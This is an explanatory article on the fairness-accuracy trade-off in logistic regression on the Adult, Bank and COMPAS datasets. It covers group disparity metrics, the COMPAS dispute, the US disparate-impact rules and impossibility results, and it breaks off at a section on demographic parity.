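# The fairness-accuracy trade-off in logistic regression on the Adult, Bank and COMPAS datasets, and the metrics used to measure it

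## The three datasets, logistic regression and the question

In machine learning, the fairness-accuracy trade-off is the predictive accuracy a model loses when a developer requires it to treat demographic groups more alike. Researchers usually study it in binary classification, where a model sorts people into two classes, such as those who will repay a loan and those who will not. Much of this work uses logistic regression, a simple model, trained on a few public datasets about people. Three of these are Adult, used to predict income; Bank, used to predict who will take up a savings product offered by telephone; and COMPAS, used to predict which criminal defendants the police will arrest again. The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups being compared, such as sex, race or age.

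### From a record to a prediction

The first row of Adult, as it appears in Hugging Face's *uci adult income*, describes a 39-year-old man with a bachelor's degree. He has never married, does clerical work for a state government, works 40 hours a week and had a capital gain of $2,174. The last column holds the outcome, or label, which for him is an income of $50,000 or less. A classifier predicts the label from the other columns. By convention, an income above $50,000 is the positive class, coded 1, so he is in the negative class.

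Logistic regression starts by turning the record into a list of numbers, x. Age and hours are numbers already, and a category such as "state government" becomes a 1 if it applies and a 0 if it does not. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, write θ for the weights and give the formula as

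p(y = 1 | x, θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θᵀx))

where θᵀx is the weighted sum. A sum of zero gives a probability of one half, a large positive sum gives a probability near 1, and a large negative sum gives one near 0. If the clerk's sum came to −1.39, the model would put his chance of a high income at 0.20.

Training means choosing the weights, and logistic regression chooses those that minimise the log loss,

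L(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

which adds up, over everyone in the training data, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The clerk did not have a high income. A model that put his chance at 0.20 gave probability 0.80 to the truth, and he adds 0.22 to the loss. A model that put it at 0.90 gave the truth only 0.10, and he adds 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore cost far more than hesitant ones.

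To turn this probability into a decision, the usual rule is to predict the positive class when the probability is at least 0.5, or equivalently when θᵀx is at least zero. The points where θᵀx = 0 form the decision boundary. The sign of a person's θᵀx shows which side of the boundary they are on, and its absolute value is proportional to their distance from it.

A confusion matrix sorts cases into four cells by decision and label. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, provides a real example. It examined a commercial risk score, also called COMPAS, that a Florida county used in pretrial decisions. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and followed 7,214 people for two years.

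| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 2,681 true negatives | 1,282 false positives |
| New arrest | 1,216 false negatives | 2,035 true positives |

Accuracy is the share of people in the two correct cells, here 4,716 of 7,214, or 65.4%. The false positive rate is the share of the 3,963 people with no new arrest whom the score wrongly flagged, 32.3%. The false negative rate is the share of the 3,251 rearrested people whom the score had marked as low risk, 37.4%. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but very different error rates. One classifier can also have the same accuracy in two groups but a higher false positive rate in one and a higher false negative rate in the other. ProPublica reported this second pattern for Black and white defendants, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits that investigation with helping to propel research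 on algorithmic fairness.

### Adult, Bank and COMPAS

Adult is the oldest of the three datasets. Barry Becker extracted it from the 1994 census database and, with Ronny Kohavi, donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1996. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) traces the rows to the March 1994 Current Population Survey, a survey of US households. The repository's *Adult* (1996) page lists 48,842 people and 14 features, including education, occupation, marital status and working hours. Becker kept only people over 16 with some weekly working hours and an adjusted gross income above $100.

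Some 3,620 rows have missing values. Many researchers drop them, leaving 45,222 rows, as Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) do in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*. Sex is the usual sensitive attribute. According to Zafar and colleagues' counts, 31.2% of men in the cleaned table (9,539 of 30,527) had incomes above $50,000, compared with 11.4% of women (1,669 of 14,695). These shares are the two groups' base rates, and the gap between them explains much of what happens when a constraint pushes the predictions for the two groups closer together.

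Race is the common alternative, usually coded as white or non-white. The base rate is 26.2% for white people and 15.8% for non-white people, but the non-white group includes both Black people (12.6%) and Asian and Pacific Islander people (28.3%). A model could therefore close the gap between white and non-white people while leaving most of the gap between white and Black people.

Bank comes from the telephone marketing of a Portuguese bank, and the label is whether the client subscribed to a term deposit, a fixed-term savings product. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* (2012) page has two full versions. One has 41,188 rows and 20 inputs and covers May 2008 to November 2010, and the other is older and has 45,211 rows and fewer inputs. Zafar and colleagues used the first and split clients by whether they were between 25 and 60. Of the clients in that age range, 10.1% subscribed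 (3,970 of 39,210), compared with 33.9% of the younger and older clients together (670 of 1,978). The smaller group is under 5% of the table, so a test set of 30% of the rows contains about 590 people from it.

*FairRF* (2026) and *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) instead divide Bank into young and old at 25, and the latter uses yet another version of the table, with 30,488 rows. Le Quy and colleagues used the 45,211-row version and took marital status as the sensitive attribute in their test. Two papers that report results on Bank may therefore use different rows and compare different groups.

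ProPublica assembled the COMPAS data from public records in Broward County, Florida. It obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016. The label is a new arrest within two years, which is not quite the same as a new offence. Requiring two years of follow-up left the 7,214 people in the confusion matrix above. Removing those whose score ProPublica could not tie to a charge within 30 days left 6,172.

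Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, kept only the 5,278 COMPAS defendants who were Black or white. A new arrest was recorded for 52.3% of the 3,175 Black defendants and 39.1% of the 2,103 white defendants. Their logistic regression predicted this label from age category, gender, race, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, without using the commercial score. Race and sex are the usual sensitive attributes.

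Researchers treat the positive class as the favourable one on Adult and Bank, but on COMPAS the positive class is reoffending. A positive prediction there can count against a person's release, which is why *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* lists "no recidivism" as the favourable label. A higher rate of positive predictions is therefore an advantage to a group on Adult and Bank but a disadvantage on COMPAS.

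### What a point of accuracy is worth

The simplest classifier ignores each person's data and gives everyone the more common label. Its accuracy can be calculated from the counts in the two papers by Zafar and colleagues.

| Dataset | Rows | Positive class | Base rate by group | Overall base rate | Accuracy of always predicting the majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Men 31.2%, women 11.4% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
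| Bank | 41,188 | Subscribed to the deposit | Aged 25 to 60 10.1%, others 33.9% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | New arrest within two years | Black 52.3%, white 39.1% | 47.0% | 53.0% |

A trained model's contribution is its accuracy above the figure in the last column. On COMPAS, Zafar and colleagues' unconstrained model, trained for accuracy alone, was right 66.8% of the time, a gain of 13.8 points. A constraint that lowered accuracy by one point would remove about a fourteenth of that gain.

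On Bank, however, a one-point loss of accuracy would leave the logistic regression of Le Quy and colleagues less accurate than a rule that never predicts a subscription. Their model reached 88.55%, but 88.3% of clients in their version of the table declined, so the gain over that rule was about a quarter of a point. Their Adult model reached 78.6%, 3.4 points above the baseline. That is probably a low estimate of what logistic regression can do on Adult, since the model identified fewer than a third of the people with high incomes. Results also depend on how the data are handled. On COMPAS, again with only Black and white defendants, Le Quy and colleagues got 64.1%, about 2.7 points below Zafar and colleagues with the same type of model.

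A rule that gives everyone the same prediction gives every group the same rate of positive predictions, so a model can always reach this kind of equality by giving up its whole accuracy gain over the baseline. On Bank, that gain is only a quarter of a percentage point for the model of Le Quy and colleagues, but a bank has no use for a model that predicts no subscribers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a model gets right, shows this problem better than plain accuracy, because any constant rule scores exactly 50%. On that measure, the models of Le Quy and colleagues scored 57.2% on Bank, 62.5% on Adult and 63.0% on COMPAS. A small accuracy loss on Bank is therefore weak evidence that fairness requires little loss of predictive performance.

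### The Pareto frontier

A developer can tighten a fairness constraint by degrees, so a single pair of numbers rarely describes the trade-off. A chart describes it better, with accuracy on the vertical axis and the disparity between groups on the horizontal axis. Each trained model is a point, and the top left is best.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unconstrained model is 85% accurate and the two groups' rates of positive predictions differ by 18 points. A second model has 84% accuracy and a difference of 8 points, a third has 82% and 10 points, and a fourth has 80% and 1 point. There is no reason to choose the third, because the second is both more accurate and fairer. The other three make up the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which neither accuracy nor fairness can improve without the other getting worse.

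The shape of the frontier is more informative than its endpoints. In this example, removing the first 10 points of disparity lowers accuracy by one point, and removing the next 7 lowers it by four. A paper that reports only the first step will therefore make the trade-off look milder than one that reports only the total change. Moving from the third model to the second improves accuracy and reduces disparity, which shows only that the third model was a poor starting point, not that there is no trade-off.

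A frontier depends on the models tried and the measures on the axes. Zafar and colleagues can guarantee that their constrained models are Pareto optimal, but only for training loss and a mathematical proxy for disparity, so they had to measure accuracy and disparity on new people.

### Why logistic regression

The main reason for using logistic regression as the test model is that its log loss is convex, so a point with no lower point nearby is the lowest overall. As Zafar and colleagues point out, this lets a computer find the best weights efficiently. It also means that when a constrained and an unconstrained model differ, the difference comes from the constraint and not from a training run that stopped at a point that was only the lowest nearby. Many other models, including neural networks, lack this guarantee.

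The weights of a logistic regression are also easy to interpret. ProPublica fitted one to see which defendants received a medium or high COMPAS score, and the weight on the number of prior offences was 0.269. Each additional prior offence therefore multiplied the odds of such a score by e^0.269, or about 1.31, with the other features held fixed. A researcher can likewise compare the weights with and without a fairness constraint to see which ones it changed.

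The third reason people give is that on small tables a simple model comes close to the best achievable accuracy. There is less support for this one. On Adult and Bank, Zafar and colleagues found that logistic regression and support vector machines performed about equally well under their constraints, but a support vector machine is also a convex classifier, so matching it is weak evidence. The comparison on COMPAS is more informative. The commercial score, which uses 137 questions, was right for 65.4% of ProPublica's 7,214 defendants, while the logistic regression with five features was right for 66.8% of the 5,278. The two groups are not identical, so the small difference should not count for much, but the longer questionnaire plainly did not make the commercial score much more accurate.

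### The question

The question is how much accuracy a logistic regression loses for a given reduction in disparity, and whether the answer holds beyond these three datasets. The second part matters as much as the first because fairness research has relied on very few datasets. Fabris and colleagues counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 19 of Bank in 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) cites an earlier finding that 90% of fairness papers use no more than three datasets. *FairRF*, from January 2026, still tests on Adult, Bank and COMPAS.

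Fabris and colleagues think that experiments on Adult and COMPAS cannot support broad claims about the real world, partly because the data are flawed. The three datasets still differ in useful ways. The smaller group has the lower base rate on Adult and by far the higher one on Bank. On COMPAS, the classes are nearly balanced and a positive prediction is unfavorable to the person. A result that holds on all three has passed a modest test, but one that appears only on Bank may reflect little more than that dataset's 88.7% baseline.

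## How group disparity is measured

Researchers measure disparity between groups in many ways, whereas accuracy has one usual definition. Different disparity metrics can give widely different results for the same model. For example, one logistic regression on COMPAS has a gap between Black and white defendants of about 1 point on one metric and 30 points on another.

Zafar and colleagues' unconstrained model had a false positive rate of 35% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. Its false negative rate was 31% for Black defendants and 61% for white defendants. Applying these rates to all 5,278 defendants gives a confusion matrix for each group.

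| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, predicted high risk (true positives) | 1,146 | 321 |
| New arrest, predicted low risk (false negatives) | 515 | 501 |
| No new arrest, predicted high risk (false positives) | 530 | 218 |
| No new arrest, predicted low risk (true negatives) | 984 | 1,063 |
| Total | 3,175 | 2,103 |

The counts are approximate because Zafar and colleagues averaged the rates over five random test sets and published them to two decimal places. They give an overall accuracy of 66.6%, close to the reported 66.8%.

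In the formulas, ŷ is the model's prediction, y is the recorded outcome and z is the group, either a or b. Predictions and outcomes are 1 for the positive class (here "high risk" and a new arrest) and 0 otherwise. P(ŷ = 1 | z = a) is the share of group a with a positive prediction.

### The rate of positive predictions

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. The demographic parity gap is the size of the difference

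P(ŷ = 1 | z = a) − P(ŷ = 1 | z = b)

The COMPAS model predicts high risk for 52.8% of Black defendants and 25.6% of white defendants, so the gap is 27 points.

The main argument for this metric is that its formula does not use the recorded outcome y. Zafar and colleagues recommend it for settings such as hiring and lending, where the labels may be the biased decisions of earlier managers or loan officers. Using those labels to measure disparity would mean assuming that those decisions were correct.

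The main objection to demographic parity is that it treats real differences in outcomes between groups the same as false ones. On Adult, a model that made no mistakes would still have a demographic parity gap of 20 points, because the base rates of men and women differ by that much, and closing the gap would require errors. Zafar and colleagues argue that where the labels are reliable, forcing the groups' selection rates to match risks discriminating against qualified people. They note that US courts have ruled against such practices, as in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

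A classifier can also select two groups at the same rate but have very different error rates for them. Zafar and colleagues imagine police deciding which of three men and three women to stop for carrying a weapon. Two of the men and two of the women are armed. One of their fictitious classifiers stops two people of each sex, which satisfies demographic parity. It stops both armed men, but only one of the armed women, along with the unarmed woman.

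Some researchers divide the two rates instead of subtracting them. The p%-rule requires the lower rate to be at least p% of the higher one. Ratios are more sensitive when positive predictions are rare. A two-point difference gives a ratio of 0.50 when the rates are 2% and 4%, but 0.96 when they are 50% and 52%. This matters on Bank, where a typical model predicts few subscribers.

Unlike a difference, a ratio also depends on which class the researcher counts. If the COMPAS ratio counts "high risk" predictions, it is 25.6 / 52.8, or 0.48. If it counts "low risk" predictions, it is 47.2 / 74.4, or 0.63. Both fail an 80% test, but a model that predicted high risk for 14% of one group and 10% of the other would fail on high-risk predictions (0.71) and pass on low-risk ones (0.96). The 80% test comes from employment law, where it compares hiring rates. Low risk is the favourable prediction on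 COMPAS, so 0.63 is the closer equivalent.

### The four-fifths rule in US law

California's fair employment agency used the 80% figure in 1972 guidelines. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal bodies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

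Falling short of the guidelines' threshold does not settle a case. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional sequence, in which the employer could answer that the practice served a legitimate business purpose, and the applicant then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. The guidelines also lack the force of a statute. The EEOC states that under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, it can issue legislative regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

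The rule is based on the legal theory of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order could not repeal the Civil Rights Act. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC before the policy changed, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the act's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers from unfair AI hiring tools.

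The government went further in June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they "contemplate liability based on disparate effects alone". The office would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. In July the Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact standard, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission then gave up disparate-impact cases too, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

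The Uniform Guidelines still appeared to be in place in early December 2026. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rescission of their interpretive parts in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have followed. According to the agenda, the rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The White House office that reviews federal paperwork renewed the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements until June 2029, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026).

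The Supreme Court may settle more than the agencies can. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a dispute over race in middle school admissions (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). The case concerns the role of disparate-impact evidence and, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*, could affect employment law.

The p = 80 threshold comes from a rule of thumb used in the first step of one kind of employment case. Meeting it does not by itself make a hiring practice lawful, and it has no special standing for bail decisions or bank marketing.

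### Errors among people with the same outcome

If the labels are trustworthy, a researcher can compare people who turned out alike. The false positive rate gap compares people with a negative outcome, and the false negative rate gap compares people with a positive one:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, z = a) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, z = b)

P(ŷ = 0 | y = 1, z = a) − P(ŷ = 0 | y = 1, z = b)

On COMPAS, the differences in false positive and false negative rates both disadvantage Black defendants. Of those with no new arrest, 35% of Black defendants and 17% of white defendants were predicted to be high-risk, a gap of 18 points. Of those who did have a new arrest, 31% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants were predicted to be low-risk, a gap of 30 points.

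Whether the gap in false positive rates or in false negative rates matters more depends on what the decision does to people. Zafar and colleagues suggest that equal false positive rates may be enough in pretrial decisions, because jailing someone who would not have reoffended is arguably worse than releasing someone who will. For loans, where the positive class is repayment, they would look at false negatives, people who were refused credit but would have repaid it.

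The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z). The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate, so this gap equals the false negative rate gap, here 30 points. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the metric in 2016 for settings where the positive class is favourable, such as lending, where people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. On COMPAS, the favourable prediction is low risk, so the equivalent metric would compare how often each group's defendants with no new arrest are rated low risk, and the gap would be 18 points. Two papers can therefore report equal opportunity gaps of 18 and 30 points for identical predictions if one codes reoffending as positive and the other as negative.

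Equalized odds, from the same paper, requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. This stops a developer from fixing one kind of error by shifting the unfairness to the other. Researchers usually reduce it to one number, either the larger of the two gaps or their average. For the COMPAS model, the larger gap is 30 points and the average is 24. If a table is labeled only "equalized odds", readers can't tell which number it reports. The average can also look acceptable when one of the gaps is still large.

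Any error in the labels affects all these metrics. A defendant who reoffended without getting caught is recorded as having no new arrest, so a high-risk prediction for that defendant counts as an error. In lending data outside the standard datasets, nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, so the metrics cover only the people whom earlier decision-makers accepted.

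### What a prediction means in each group

A judge or a loan officer sees the prediction first and learns the outcome later, if at all. Predictive parity takes this point of view. It requires that the share of positive predictions that prove correct, often called precision, be the same in every group:

P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, z = a) = P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, z = b)

Among defendants whom the COMPAS model labelled high risk, 68% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants had a new arrest. Among those it labelled low risk, 34% of Black defendants and 32% of white defendants had one. Zafar and colleagues think these kinds of measures suit cases where acting on a positive prediction is expensive, such as a diagnosis that leads to costly treatment.

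High-risk predictions were wrong for 32% of the Black defendants who received them and 40% of the white defendants. This disparity disadvantages white defendants, although the false positive rate is twice as high for Black defendants. Both metrics count the same people, the 530 Black and 218 white defendants who were predicted high risk but had no new arrest. The false positive rate divides each count by everyone in the group with no new arrest, while the share of wrong high-risk predictions, which is one minus precision, divides it by everyone in the group predicted high risk.

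Calibration within groups applies a similar idea to the score s, before any threshold turns it into a decision. For every value of the score,

P(y = 1 | s, z = a) = P(y = 1 | s, z = b)

If 70% of Black defendants with a given score are rearrested, then 70% of white defendants with that score should be too, so that the score means the same thing for both groups. A confusion matrix isn't enough to check this, because its four cells don't include the scores.

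A calibrated score can still have unequal precision across groups. Suppose everyone predicted to be high risk has a true risk of either 60% or 90%, and the score reports it correctly. Precision is then 75% in a group whose predicted high-risk members are split equally between the two levels, and 66% in a group with 80% of them at the lower level. The 9-point precision gap in the COMPAS model therefore does not prove that its scores mean different things for Black and white defendants.

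The main objection to calibration is that it is too weak a requirement, because it constrains what scores mean on average but not how well they separate individuals. For example, a score that gave every Black defendant 0.523 and every white defendant 0.391, the two groups' base rates, would be calibrated within both groups. With a threshold of 0.5, it would label every Black defendant high risk and every white defendant low risk.

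### Overall accuracy and mean scores

The simplest metric is the gap in overall accuracy, P(ŷ = y | z = a) − P(ŷ = y | z = b). Equal accuracy across groups is a reasonable goal when false positives and false negatives are about equally harmful. The COMPAS model is right for 67.1% of Black defendants and 65.8% of white defendants. Because the published rates are rounded, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 points, but it is small either way.

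The accuracy gap between Black and white defendants is only 1 point because different types of error offset each other. About half of the model's mistakes on Black defendants are false positives (530 of 1,045), compared with 30% of its mistakes on white defendants (218 of 719). A person wrongly labelled high risk might go to jail, and one wrongly labelled low risk might go home, but accuracy counts both errors equally.

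The remaining metrics compare mean scores, so they don't need a threshold. The simplest is the difference between the groups' mean scores, E[s | z = a] − E[s | z = b]. It is useful when the developer does not know where users will set the threshold, or expects them to use several. A stricter version, balance for the positive class, compares mean scores only among people whose outcome was positive. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) classifies an older "difference of means" test as a variant of it.

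For logistic regression, the simple version has a convenient property. At the lowest point of the log loss, its slope with respect to every weight is zero, which means that for each feature j

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for person i. If the race feature in the COMPAS model is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones, the equation says that the predicted probabilities of the Black defendants add up to the number of them who had a new arrest. With a constant term in the model, the same is true of white defendants. On the training data, then, each group's mean score equals its base rate, and the gap in mean scores is about 13 points.

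The groups' mean scores, 0.52 and 0.39, differ by 13 points, about half of the 27-point gap in high-risk predictions. The threshold of 0.5 lies between the two means, so a moderate difference in scores probably moves many people across it. The main objection to comparing mean scores is that decisions are what affect defendants, and a metric that ignores the threshold can understate how much those decisions differ between the groups.

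The next table collects the results. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Metric | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions (demographic parity) | 53% | 26% | 27 points |
| False positive rate | 35% | 17% | 18 points |
| False negative rate | 31% | 61% | 30 points |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | 69% | 39% | 30 points |
| Equalized odds, larger gap | | | 30 points |
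| Equalized odds, average gap | | | 24 points |
| Precision (predictive parity) | 68% | 60% | 9 points |
| Overall accuracy | 67% | 66% | 1 point |
| Mean score, training data | 52% | 39% | 13 points |

A developer who wanted to call this model fair could report the one-point gap in accuracy between groups, a critic could report the 30-point gap, and both figures would be correct. The accuracy lost by making a model fair on COMPAS therefore depends on which fairness metric is used. If the metric is equal accuracy across groups, a model that already nearly meets it would need hardly any change.

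### The dispute over COMPAS

The same ambiguity led to a public argument in 2016 about the commercial COMPAS score. ProPublica called the score biased against Black defendants because of its error rates. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that the score was calibrated. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the figures on both sides.

ProPublica's cut-off for a high score was 5 out of 10. Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.9% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) had a high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those with a new arrest, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score. The logistic regression of Zafar and colleagues had the same pattern.

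Defenders of COMPAS instead compared recidivism among defendants with the same score. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in a rejoinder to ProPublica that Long quotes, wrote that a given score "translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race". ProPublica's own figures are broadly consistent with this. Combined with overall rearrest rates of 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants, they imply that about 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with a high score were rearrested.

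Both sides of the COMPAS debate had their numbers right. When base rates differ, a score that is calibrated within groups will almost always have unequal error rates, so each side was criticizing the other for failing a standard that could almost never be met alongside its own. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) attributes the bitterness of the debate partly to a lack of clarity about how people were assessing fairness. Clearer terms would have shortened the debate, but the two sides would still have had to decide which metric matters.

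### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Many researchers value both standards and look for a compromise where they conflict. The philosopher Long disagrees because he thinks a gap in false positive rates does not measure unfairness.

He starts with the decision. A judge who knows only a defendant's risk must weigh a possible wrongful detention against a possible wrongful release. If TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the values of the four outcomes, detaining is the better choice in expectation when the risk exceeds

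p* = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

If correct decisions count as 0, wrongful detention as −3 and wrongful release as −1, the threshold for detention is 3/4. Long does not insist on this way of weighing outcomes, but he thinks any defensible view will produce some threshold. If detention is equally bad for members of both groups, fairness requires the same threshold for both.

This is why he considers calibration necessary. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants but only a 60% risk for Black defendants, and judges detained everyone who scored 8. The chance that a detention was unnecessary would be 20% for a white defendant at that score and 40% for a Black defendant. The judges would in effect be using a lower risk threshold for Black defendants without knowing it.

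Equalizing false positive rates usually requires setting different thresholds for different groups. To bring the rates of 35% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants together this way, a court would have to detain some white defendants at levels of risk at which it released Black defendants. Long treats the gap as inevitable whenever groups with different base rates face the same threshold on a calibrated score. This describes the COMPAS figures well but is slightly too strong, since the gap can disappear if the score is much more informative for the group with the higher base rate.

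In Long's central example, a teacher marks two class sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, 20% of the teacher's Bs go to papers that deserved an A. That makes 2 wrong Bs among the 20 A papers in Section 1, a rate of 10%, and 4 among the 10 A papers in Section 2, a rate of 40%. A student in Section 2 with an undeserved B complains of facing four times the risk. Long replies that being in Section 1 would not have helped, because the teacher would have marked the paper the same way there. He argues that the student therefore has no complaint of group unfairness, and that if no member of the group has such a complaint, the gap in error rates alone does not make the procedure unfair.

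Long also considers a case in which the authorities use COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would again require a higher threshold for Black defendants, which would deny some of them money that equally risky white defendants received. He concludes that equal false positive rates seemed right in the bail case only because the group with the higher base rate was also the disadvantaged one.

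The argument depends on which risk counts. Long uses the risk as the teacher sees it, which is 20% for any paper with a B. The student knows that the paper deserved an A, and among such papers the risk was 40% in one section and 10% in the other. Long is right that moving this one paper would not have changed its mark. But if the teacher applies the same standard to both sections, the A papers in Section 2 must more often look like B papers, and the students there could fairly object to a standard that is so poor at identifying their good work. Long partly allows for this objection, since he accepts that a calibrated procedure can be unfair if it is less accurate than it needs to be. A large gap in false positive rates is then a reason to look for better features, but not to set different thresholds.

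Long also concedes that a higher threshold for Black defendants may be justified if detention does more harm to them and their communities, as he thinks there are many reasons to believe. The justification would be that harm, not the error rate. He also concedes that the COMPAS score predicts rearrest, while judges want to know about reoffending. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score that is perfectly calibrated to arrests will overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend, and so will fail by Long's own standard.

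## What can be proved about accuracy and fairness

The dispute over COMPAS was a conflict between two fairness metrics, and it would have arisen even if nobody had minded losing accuracy. The conflict between fairness and accuracy concerns how many correct predictions a developer must give up to satisfy a single fairness metric. Because people call both conflicts trade-offs, they can easily mistake a proof about one for a proof about the other.

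### Why equal precision means unequal error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tied the metrics in the COMPAS dispute together in one equation. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of the pN people with a positive outcome, the classifier finds a share 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. The number of true positives is therefore

TP = pN(1 − FNR)

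Write PPV (positive predictive value) for precision. For every true positive there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying TP by this ratio gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people with a negative outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds for any classifier and any group, because it only rearranges the four cells of a confusion matrix. The first factor is the odds of a positive outcome in the group, which the developer does not control. If a classifier has the same precision and false negative rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate must differ between them.

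In Zafar and colleagues' data, the base rates of 52.3% for Black and 39.1% for white defendants give odds of 1.10 and 0.64. Suppose a classifier has a precision of 64% and a false negative rate of 45% in both groups. The other two factors multiply to 0.31, and the false positive rates must be about 34% for Black defendants and 20% for white ones. (Chouldechova kept more defendants, 3,696 Black and 2,454 white, with base rates of 51% and 39%. Those figures give 32% and 20%.)

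A developer can shift this discrepancy from one metric to another but cannot remove it. Keeping precision at 64% and bringing both groups' false positive rates to 20% would leave a false negative rate of 45% for white defendants and 68% for Black defendants. Giving both groups the same error rates, for example a false positive rate of 27% and a false negative rate of 45%, would make precision 69% for Black defendants and 57% for white defendants. The only exception is a classifier with 100% precision, which has no false positives in either group.

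Chouldechova also calculated the gap's effect under a crude sentencing policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty is longer for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the difference equals the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating adds a year, a gap of 14 percentage points makes a difference of about seven weeks. She found that a large imbalance remained at the higher cutoff preferred by critics who thought ProPublica had set its cutoff for a high score too low.

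### The Kleinberg theorem

Chouldechova's equation applies to yes-or-no decisions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores behind those decisions. They showed that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the features predict every outcome with certainty. The first condition is calibration within groups, in the strict sense that 30% of the people who score 0.3 in each group must have a positive outcome. The second is balance for the positive class, and the third is balance for the negative class, which is the same requirement for people with a negative outcome.

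A short proof follows the presentation by Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*. Let m₁ be the mean score of people with a positive outcome and m₀ that of people with a negative one. If both balance conditions hold, these two numbers are the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's mean score equal to its base rate p, so

(1 − p)m₀ + p·m₁ = p

which rearranges to m₀ = p(1 − m₁ + m₀). Only p differs between the groups, so the equation can hold for both of them only if the bracket is zero. That requires m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction.

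The proof uses only one consequence of calibration, that each group's mean score equals its base rate. An unconstrained logistic regression with a constant term and race among its features meets this condition on its training data, so its scores on COMPAS cannot be balanced, whatever other features it uses.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Neither is true of COMPAS, where the base rates differ by 13 percentage points and a model is right two-thirds of the time. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's intuition. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up.

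Accepting a less accurate model does not resolve this conflict. If anything, a more accurate model would ease it.

### The most accurate classifier under demographic parity

The second conflict is between accuracy and a single fairness metric, and the accuracy lost by satisfying the metric can be calculated. Suppose a developer knew η, each person's true probability of a positive outcome given their features. With no fairness constraint, the most accurate rule is to predict the positive class whenever η exceeds 1/2.

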